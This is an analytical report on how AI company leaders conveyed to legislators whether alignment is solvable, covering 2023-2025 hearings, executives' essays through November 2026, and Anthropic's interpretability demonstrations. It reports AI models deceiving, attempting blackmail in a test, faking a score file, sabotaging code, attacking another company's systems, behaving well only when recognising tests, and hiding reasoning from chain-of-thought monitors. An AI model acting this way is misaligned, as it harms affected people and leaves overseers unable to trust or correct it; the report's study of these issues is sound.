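The count below of senators' questions at the July hearing is based on the official transcript (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). It starts after the opening statements and treats each new subject a senator raised as one line of questioning, however many follow-ups it had. It leaves out rhetorical questions and the invitation to make closing comments. Another reader might split or merge a few of the entries.

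| Subject | Lines of questioning |
|---|---|
| Elections, faked media, scams and the use of people's likenesses | 4 |
| Self-regulation, lawsuits, incident reporting and general recommendations | 4 |
| Control of AI systems, including superhuman AI and ways to shut systems down | 3 |
| Privacy, payment for data and creative work | 3 |
| Chips, China and other foreign competition | 2 |
| Company ownership and overseas labour | 2 |
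| Who should test models, and the risks of open models | 2 |
| Researchers' access to social media data | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** |

Three of the 21 lines of questioning, all from Blumenthal, were about whether people could keep control of AI. He asked whether people could counter a dangerous superhuman AI, whether the law should require "safety brakes" that could terminate a system, and how AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn a chatbot into an agent, related to such brakes. None of the 21 lines concerned energy. Two concerned foreign competition, and one of these led to a long discussion of Taiwan's chip factories.

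No senator asked about interpretability. Amodei raised it himself when Senator Amy Klobuchar was asking about access to social media data, saying that Anthropic had several research efforts to look inside AI systems and see why they made their decisions. Klobuchar ran out of time and handed over to her colleagues before he could describe the findings. Blumenthal promised to "circle back to the black box algorithms", which he called a major topic of interest, but the transcript contains no later question about them.

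No one asked Amodei how Anthropic knew that constitutional AI was improving, either. He made that claim when Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the company told its model not to help large firms make a profit. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. This was a fair point about whose intentions a model should follow, and arguably a question about alignment in itself.

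The transcript also shows how an executive's written testimony can reach an official before the hearing begins. Amodei had written that the power of an AI system depends on how many chips are used to train it, how fast those chips are and how effective the algorithms are. In his opening statement, Blumenthal used the same three factors, in almost the same words, to explain the pace of AI development, without mentioning Amodei. He also introduced Anthropic as a company founded to develop AI that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", a phrase Anthropic uses about its own work.

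Leach found that senators on the subcommittee dropped qualifications from claims about AI's benefits. Blumenthal also dropped them from claims about how soon superhuman AI might arrive, which made AI sound more dangerous. He told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree it was perhaps only a couple of years away. But Bengio had written that AI could reach human level within a few years or a couple of decades, and Russell had written that such breakthroughs were very difficult to predict. Amodei thought the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, though possibly not much more. Bengio, who was there as a witness, corrected the senator in his reply.

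### Kaplan's list of research projects

The fullest account of alignment research that a company gave Congress in 2023 was *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023), by Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. Kaplan submitted it for a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", which Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held on 6 December. The forum was one of a series of meetings between senators and invited experts, and participants submitted statements of up to five pages.

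Kaplan treated alignment as a technical problem with several possible approaches. He hoped that interpretability research would eventually let researchers examine a model much as programmers review code, and either find unsafe parts or provide strong guarantees that it was safe. He called this "a very difficult problem" but was "optimistic that it is tractable". He wrote that researchers understood significantly more than they had a year earlier, for example about how models memorise and copy text.

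Memorising and copying are relatively simple operations, and explaining them is far from showing that a model has no hidden aims. Kaplan did not claim otherwise, but he did not describe the gap, and a senator's adviser without technical training could easily have taken the example as a sign that the code review was getting close.

Another project, scalable oversight, addresses the problem that people may be unable to judge the work of very capable systems. Kaplan proposed having AI systems help supervise other AI systems, so that a small amount of good human feedback goes much further. He wrote that this was "already showing promise" through constitutional AI and through training on human preferences, but that both needed considerable work before they were reliable for human-level systems. He did not discuss the serious objection that the supervising model might share the faults of the model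 it was checking.

Kaplan wrote that process-oriented learning might be the most promising path to safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities". In this method, developers reward a model for doing each step of a task well, rather than only for the final result. A model rewarded only for results may get them in ways its developers would not accept, such as deleting a failing test. Kaplan was making a large claim about systems that did not exist, and he supported it by explaining why the method should work, without giving any experimental results.

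Kaplan also wrote that language models had already shown surprising behaviours, including self-preservation and deception, and that Anthropic planned to train such tendencies into small models to study them. He stated twice that current systems did not pose an imminent concern. Both can be true, because a weak model can deceive without being able to do much damage. But the reassurance depends on models staying weak, and it is not evidence of progress in removing the deception.

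Kaplan presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company would apply stricter safety standards to more dangerous models, as a possible "prototype" for regulation, but he did not ask for a particular law. He wrote that the policy "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic had written the policy itself, so no regulator could enforce it at that stage. Kaplan asked for less than Amodei had in July, though a five-page statement mostly about research is not good evidence that the company had changed its mind about mandatory tests.

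Other participants were much less hopeful in what they told the senators. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on alignment for many years. Kaplan, by contrast, wrote that making AI safe might be easy, but that it was crucial to prepare for worse outcomes. Both were making predictions about systems that nobody had built. A senator who read both statements would at least have learned that the experts disagreed about whether the problem could be solved in time, which was hard to learn from either one alone.

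### From rules to competition

The two 2023 hearings were subtitled "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" and "Principles for Regulation". Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The other witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft and the chief executives of AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The May 2023 panel had included one academic and the July 2023 panel had included two, but the 2025 panel had none.

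Altman's position on regulation had also changed. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system in which the government approved AI in advance. Altman said it would be disastrous. In 2023 he had proposed licences only for the most capable models, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and a senator could reasonably have asked whether OpenAI had since learned something about alignment that made licences less necessary.

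Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, testified on 25 June 2025 to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Clark asked for stronger controls on chip exports and more government testing of AI models. He also connected alignment to the committee's subject. He argued that a country that neglected safety would lose the race, because nobody would want an AI system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. The month before, Anthropic had reported that one of its models attempted blackmail in a fictional test scenario.

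Titles and witness lists are a cruder measure than a count of questions, and they mostly reflect what committees wanted to discuss. The hearings were also held by different committees with different responsibilities, and control of the Senate had passed from Democrats to Republicans. The change is therefore poor evidence that executives had lost interest in alignment. They had also raised competition before, as Amodei's first recommendation in July 2023 was to secure the supply of chips and maintain America's lead. But a witness invited to explain how to win a race has less opportunity to explain what remains unsolved, and there are fewer other witnesses to bring it up.

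Chief executives Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Speakers there do not testify under oath, but company representatives did so before the New York City Council on 5 October. None of the representatives could give a figure for the risk of a catastrophe, and former employees at the same hearing contradicted the companies' accounts.

No accepted method exists for calculating the probability that a future AI system will cause a catastrophe, so the missing number is not necessarily a sign of evasion. A confident figure would have deserved as much suspicion as Bengio's factor of 100. Without such a method, though, the companies were asking the public to accept a risk that they could not measure.

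Former employees may know what a company has tried privately and how its internal tests went. Bengio and Russell could tell senators that alignment was unsolved, but they could not give them this information about Anthropic. Former employees may also have grievances or know only their own part of the organisation, and their knowledge goes out of date after they leave. Even so, when they contradict a company under oath, they give legislators a specific factual disagreement to investigate, which the academics' general warnings did not.

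## How solvable do company leaders' essays make alignment look?

Executives have more room in an essay than at a hearing, and they choose which questions to address. Between October 2024 and November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote at length about where AI was heading. Their essays mostly make alignment look solvable if developers take enough time, but they rely largely on forecasts and personal convictions. The results they report are much narrower than these claims, and by the autumn of 2026 some of the most relevant results were discouraging.

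### Hope without a claim about alignment

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), the most hopeful of the essays, describes what AI could do for medicine, the economy and peace. According to The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all*, it looks at the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei thought could happen by 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) explained that in the earlier essay he had imagined a world in which "the risks had been addressed". To write about AI's benefits, he assumed that alignment had succeeded, so the essay's optimism is not evidence that anyone had achieved this or soon would.

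Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) has a similar gap, giving years for several new capabilities but none for alignment. He wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" (quoted in TechRadar), meaning AI far more capable than people. The path forward he suggested began with solving the alignment problem, followed by making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not say whether he expected alignment to be solved by the time superintelligence arrived.

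### The 2027 target

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) was much more specific. It contains all four kinds of statement that the leaders make about alignment, and an official would need to check each kind differently.

| Kind of statement | Example from the essay | How an official could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a result | Researchers found over 30 million features (patterns of activity that they link to recognisable concepts) in one Claude model | Read the research, and ask outsiders to try the method on a model they can open up |
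| Forecast | Interpretability will probably become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years | Wait until 2030 to 2035, or ask for milestones along the way |
| Company target | Anthropic aims to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 | Ask Anthropic how it measures this and what it has measured so far |
| Personal conviction | Researchers are "on the right track" | Ask what finding would change his mind |

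Amodei also admitted that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. People outside the field are often alarmed to learn this, he wrote, and "they are right to be concerned". When a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses some words over others. He concluded that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that they did not intend, and so struggle to rule it out. This admission deserves more weight than his optimism, because it describes the present and is awkward for a company that sells these models.

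His evidence of progress was real but partial. He estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be at most 3% of them. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams were examining a model that their colleagues had deliberately tampered with, which is easier than examining one that may have nothing wrong with it.

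Amodei's forecast of five to ten years from April 2025 puts the scanner's arrival between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scanner would arrive three to nine years after the systems that most need scanning. He acknowledged the problem, calling it a race between interpretability and model intelligence. An official who remembered only that he felt "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way" would not know about this gap.

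Meeting the 2027 target would close much of that gap, but it is a goal, not a prediction, and Amodei's essay does not define "reliably" or "most". Developers also can't directly measure whether they have found "most model problems", because they can't count the ones they have missed. They can partly get around this by planting flaws and counting how many the tools catch, provided the planted flaws resemble natural ones.

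The target is still open, and its deadline is either the end of 2026 or sometime in 2027, depending on how one reads "by". In September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei listed interpretability among the areas companies would have more time to work on if development slowed. This suggests that he thought a good deal of work remained, though it does not show that Anthropic will miss the target.

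In April 2025, he wanted only modest action from governments. He thought it made no sense to require interpretability tests by law, because nobody could yet say what companies should be required to do. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices and that the United States restrict chip exports to China. If democracies had a lead of one or two years over China, he argued, they could use some of that time to get interpretability right.

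### Asking for more time

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) dealt with the dangers that *Machines of Loving Grace* had set aside. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises its claims that world-changing AI could be two years away and that an AI seizing power was plausible but not inevitable. Amodei still asked for export controls, research into safe AI and transparency rules. He wrote "I believe deeply in our ability to prevail", a conviction that concerned humanity's spirit as much as any technical method.

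Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting companies to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Other organisations investigated the reported attack, but the botnet is a forecast, which he presented as a worry rather than a calculation.

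The essay's main claim about alignment is that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This may be the most important sentence in any of the essays for an official who wants to know how solvable alignment is, because it implies that the remaining work would take years rather than decades. Amodei argues that researchers finally have something worth studying, because current models can deceive and cheat. The models of 2023 could not do so to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria.

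That is a good reason to expect useful research, but it gives little indication of how long the research will take. Even if models were a year away from the critical level, two extra years would end in September 2029, before the earliest date in his forecast for an "MRI for AI". Other methods might be enough without it, and he wrote in 2025 that partial progress in interpretability also helps. Still, an official should treat "a year or two" as his judgement of how much extra time would make a worthwhile difference, not as an estimate of when alignment will be solved.

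He also asked for more than he had before. He wanted governments to require every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for a law. He wanted companies in democracies to agree to limit the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

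Pachocki had reached a similar view six days earlier in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). As Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes him, he believed that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. This too is a judgement, but he backed it with a result from inside the company. OpenAI's main way of supervising its models has been to read their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It chose not to train that reasoning to look good, so that models would not learn to hide their intentions there. Infobae's *La IA ya abre cualquier computadora* (2026) reports his admission that internal evaluations showed this monitoring becoming steadily less dependable, for three reasons:

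- models now mix their reasoning with the use of tools and with messages to other AI systems;
- they have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it;
- they can do more without writing anything down.

According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ми створили інопланетний розум*, Pachocki also said that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released three days earlier, was better aligned than its predecessor, though safety as a whole still lagged behind the growth in capability. A model can behave better while becoming harder to monitor, but a developer that can see less of its models' reasoning has weaker grounds for saying that their good behaviour is genuine.

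He wanted minimum safety standards, set by law or international agreement, that developers would have to meet before scaling further or releasing advanced models. Under the proposal, as described in Mediafax's *Șeful cercetării OpenAI avertizează*, independent auditors or government agencies could check compliance. Until such standards existed, he hoped companies would slow down voluntarily.

### Believing in safety and asking for a brake

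In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) made his most direct statement about whether alignment can be solved: "I believe it is possible to build AI safely". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also asked for a law letting the government block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to build successors. The rest of his proposals were risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators.

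Amodei's confidence is consistent with his call for a legal power to halt models if "possible" means possible for a developer that makes the right choices. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A legal power to halt would force careless developers to make those choices. Unlike the general pause that he calls "infeasible and undesirable", it would apply only to models that had become too capable for their safeguards.

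The essay doesn't settle how a regulator with this power would measure whether alignment had improved enough to match a gain in capability. A model could pass a test by recognising it and behaving well in response. Anthropic's promise to stop has a related weakness, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe and doesn't specify any finding that would change their minds. The proposed law would at least let someone outside the company decide whether to stop.

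Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Paul Christiano, whose knowledge of the field is comparable, disagrees. He co-invented a standard method for training models on human preferences and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the introduction to his November lectures gives his view that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry roughly an even chance of an AI takeover. Even with realistic policy responses, he considers the risk exceptionally high, and he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. Both men's estimates are judgements, but the gap between them shows that Amodei's confidence does not simply follow from knowing the field well.

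Alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. According to WPXI, Amodei said that the time would go into security and alignment, that no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives this some support. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay would now set the company back roughly as much as a twelve-week delay would have then.

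The delay, like OpenAI's wait before releasing GPT-4, is evidence of concern but not of progress on alignment. To judge progress, officials would need to know what Anthropic hoped to fix and what result in January would count as satisfactory.

### Aligned but out of control

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. It states more plainly than any of the earlier essays that solving alignment might not be enough. They wrote that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

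"People must remain in control of the future" argues that people could lose control even to an AI system that tries to do what they want. Suppose a government asks an aligned system to redesign its tax code, and the system produces a plan that no human expert can follow. Officials can approve or reject the plan, but they cannot judge it. After enough decisions of this kind, their approval becomes a formality and they are no longer in charge, even though the system has never disobeyed them.

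One could object that a perfectly aligned system would notice this and keep its plans within what people can understand, because people want to stay in charge. On that view, the example describes imperfect alignment. The disagreement is partly about what "perfectly" covers, but it also matters for policy. If Altman and Brockman are right, officials would still have to decide how capable they want AI systems to be, even if a company could truthfully announce that its system does what people intend.

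NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) sets out the essay's two principles: limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which can rise over time, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. The essay also declares that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. By contrast, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, said that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might take something like a global surveillance regime. The two positions are compatible, because a company can decline to build something even if it cannot stop everyone else. But the earlier worry about other developers remains, which is presumably why the new essay calls for every frontier developer to make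 the same commitment.

To measure the limits, OpenAI proposes a number called perplexity, which Pachocki had introduced eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It records how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the logarithm of perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

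where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. If the logarithms are natural ones, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 37% on a geometric average, and 0.76 means about 47%.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of the company's internal figures. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well, and thinks AI-driven research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

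These are among the most exact measurements in any of the essays, but they measure capability. Pachocki's condition for passing the first limit is a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought, and nobody has a comparable scale for measuring that. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training improved its models enormously over those almost three years. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that improvement.

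A limit on capability still has merit because it could protect people even if alignment stayed unsolved, but the proposal is far from being a rule. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the Altman and Brockman essay does not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance, what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement, or what role governments would have. Pachocki's September essay had been clearer about the role of governments, while Altman's own posts had moved the other way. He wrote on 14 September that companies did not need to wait for legislation to start earning trust, as Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports.

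### Whether essays help officials

One argument for officials reading these essays is how much company leaders concede in them. Amodei's frankest remark to senators in 2023 was easy to miss, but he put his admission of ignorance in the second paragraph of his April 2025 essay. A commentary in Lawfare urges legislators to "heed and match his humility", since many bills treat AI as a static technology.

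Essays also give readers an argument they can follow and test, and they leave a dated record. Anyone can see that within 19 months Amodei went from opposing mandatory interpretability tests to requesting a power to halt training, and can ask what changed. Some of what the leaders publish also puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's perplexity figures show competitors where it stands, and outside researchers who have criticised the company thanked it for releasing them.

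One argument against relying on essays is that no outside reviewer has to approve them and they have no methods section, so a reader cannot tell what evidence the author left out. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity scores, for example, because they come from the company's internal code. The authors also have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading 11 days before Amodei published his November essay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day it came out, but they were also recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the essay and even poorer evidence of why he wrote it.

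An essay can also shape which positions readers consider reasonable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz broadly welcomed Amodei's essay but complained that it caricatured people more worried than Amodei, which made Amodei's own proposals look like the sensible middle and stronger ones look extreme. An official who read only Amodei would get a poor account of the argument for stopping AI development.

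Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed with the warnings in *An Alien Mind* but said that people would take them for self-interested hype unless OpenAI revealed more about its concrete reasons for caution. His criticism holds whatever the author's motives are. Admissions usually deserve extra trust because they hurt the person who makes them, but a warning that one's product is dangerously powerful is less clear-cut because it also advertises the product. Pachocki's report that monitoring is failing is easier to believe, because customers have no reason to want a model that its maker cannot supervise.

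There is more evidence that officials reacted to the essays than that they learned about alignment from them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Neither response addressed whether a year or two would be enough to make progress on alignment.

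Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence 17 days after the September essay. Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators he proposed. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor may have much less access than an evaluator who works inside the company, and the order of events does not show that the essay influenced the accord.

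The clearest case of a legislator using an executive's essay is from May 2023, when Senator Blumenthal read Altman a warning about superhuman machine intelligence from Altman's 2015 blog post before turning to jobs.

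## What do publicized interpretability demonstrations show?

Amodei's forecast of an "MRI for AI" is based on interpretability research, which Anthropic has presented to the public in three prominent demonstrations. In May 2024 it announced that it had found millions of concepts inside a Claude model. In March 2025 it traced some of the steps between a question and an answer, and in July 2026 it identified words that a model had in some sense considered but not written. The results are real, and an outside researcher has reproduced the main findings of the latest one. But each demonstration explains only part of what happens inside a model, and none shows that a model is aligned.

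### Millions of features and one bridge

A language model produces the next word by turning text into long lists of numbers and changing them in a series of layers. Reading the numbers directly reveals little, because each concept involves many artificial neurons and each neuron plays a part in many concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to separate the concepts with a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder.

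The researchers recorded the activity halfway through the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling. They trained the autoencoder to describe each recording as a combination of features from a fixed list, and then to rebuild the original numbers from that description. The largest list had 34 million entries. Training minimised

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (total feature activity),

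where λ sets how much the second term counts. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one token.

To find out what a feature represented, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Others responded to bugs in code or to flattery.

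A feature could respond to bridges without affecting the model's behavior, so the researchers also tested the effects of changing features. When they raised the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened a feature linked to scam emails, Claude wrote one, which it would normally refuse to do. Anthropic then let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version with the bridge feature turned up. It was available for 24 hours, according to *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic's information sheet for business customers.

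The experiments are good evidence that features influence behaviour, and weaker evidence that developers can use features to control a model. A developer usually wants to change one behaviour without affecting the others, but Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

The features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity of that one middle layer. This figure measures how well the autoencoder could rebuild the numbers representing that activity, not how much of Claude's behavior anyone could explain.

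About 65% of the features in the largest list were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million working features. Amodei's 2025 essay probably counted the dead features too. By his estimate of how many concepts a small model contains, the working features would cover at most about 1% of those concepts, rather than 3%. The researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all.

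Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They did not know how many features remained to be found, and thought that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than it took to train the model.

Anthropic's public post included most of these limits. It described the features as a small subset of what the model had learned and acknowledged that researchers had yet to show that they could use them to improve safety. But it was titled *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* and called the work the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". Axios ran a bolder headline, *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), though the article itself reported the cost of the method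 and the missing features.

The business sheet made the strongest claims. It said that "nobody understands how large language models work", but it listed "regulatory readiness" among the future benefits of interpretability and said the techniques "promise an audit trail" for a model's outputs. A bank's compliance officer could easily have expected too much from this. A list of active features shows which concepts were present when the model turned down a loan, but not how the model used them to reach its decision.

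### Following an answer through the model

The second demonstration was an attempt to fill this gap. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers linked features in Claude 3.5 Haiku into "circuits", chains in which some features activate others until the model produces a word. Each chain is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by changing one link.

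For example, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that features for Texas became active first, followed by features for Austin being its capital. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step, rather than only recalling a memorised answer.

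In another test, the model wrote rhyming verse, and features for a suitable rhyme, "rabbit", were active before the line began. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

The findings about arithmetic matter more for alignment. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it said it had carried the one. When researchers gave it a harder problem with a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote out steps that led to it. OpenAI has relied on models' written reasoning to supervise them, and these examples show that such reasoning can misrepresent what a model did.

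Anthropic wrote in its post that the method captured only "a fraction of the total computation", even on short and simple prompts, and that some of what it found might come from the tools rather than the model. A person needed several hours to understand a single prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers reported in the accompanying technical paper that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore successes chosen from a larger set, which the paper acknowledges but the post does not mention.

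Anthropic did not give a percentage for how much of the computation it had explained in the post. It made a much grander claim at the end of the introduction, where it wrote that transparency into a model's mechanisms allows people to check whether the model is aligned with human values and "worthy of our trust". This may be true of complete transparency, but the method showed only part of the model's computation on short prompts.

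VentureBeat reported in a headline that Anthropic had exposed how AI "actually thinks" and found that it "sometimes lies". Anthropic's own description of the made-up calculations was closer to bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of giving an answer without caring whether it is true. The difference matters to an official because a model that lies is concealing something, whereas bullshitting may just mean that the model is bad at the task. The work also reached a legal and policy audience through *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast with one of the Anthropic researchers.

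Sparse autoencoders have proved less useful than many researchers hoped. In March 2025, the same month as Anthropic's post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a sparse autoencoder was worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's internal activity. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result does not contradict Anthropic's finding that features exist and affect behaviour, but it shows that finding features does not necessarily make them the best tool for a safety task.

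Researchers have had some practical successes with related methods. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes how Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small open model thought 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Some of the internal activity involved was associated with dates, Bible verses and the 11 September attacks, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or verse. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model answered correctly. They had found and removed the cause of the fault, but the fault was small and they already knew about it.

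Anthropic's work has also become more practical. The company describes its early research as mapping the mechanisms inside models, and says it increasingly uses its methods to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning in real models.

### Reading words that the model does not write

The third demonstration used a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026. A small change to a model's internal activity slightly alters the chance that it will say any given word, either immediately or later on. The researchers measured these effects on 1,000 passages of text and averaged them:

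J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in an earlier layer).

Averaging removes effects specific to one passage and leaves the patterns that generally make the model more likely to produce a particular word. A researcher can then use J to read the model's activity at any moment as a ranked list of words.

Suppose the model has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8, but it appears in the J-lens list partway through the computation. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for "ant", the model answered 6.

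Anthropic calls the collection of these patterns the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, but removing its most active contents reduced Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain shares a small amount of information widely and that we become conscious of that part.

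Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the J-lens as a way to see what Claude is "thinking but not saying", and gives several examples from safety work. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens list as the model wrote the false figures. In another case, researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even when its code looked unremarkable.

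These results are encouraging, but in the first case the edited file was already visible, and in the second the researchers knew that the model was misaligned. A harder test would be to give auditors a mix of normal and misaligned models, without telling them which was which, and count how many of the misaligned ones they caught and how many false alarms they raised.

The J-lens was more informative about a blackmail scenario that Anthropic uses as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in it, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Removing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the experiment does not establish how it would behave in a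 real office.

The researchers also used what they had learned to train Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through tasks and trained it to reflect on principles such as honesty, but never trained its behaviour on the tasks themselves. On a test of 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the bug as real. The score rose back to 0.22 when the researchers removed the ethics-related patterns that the training had strengthened.

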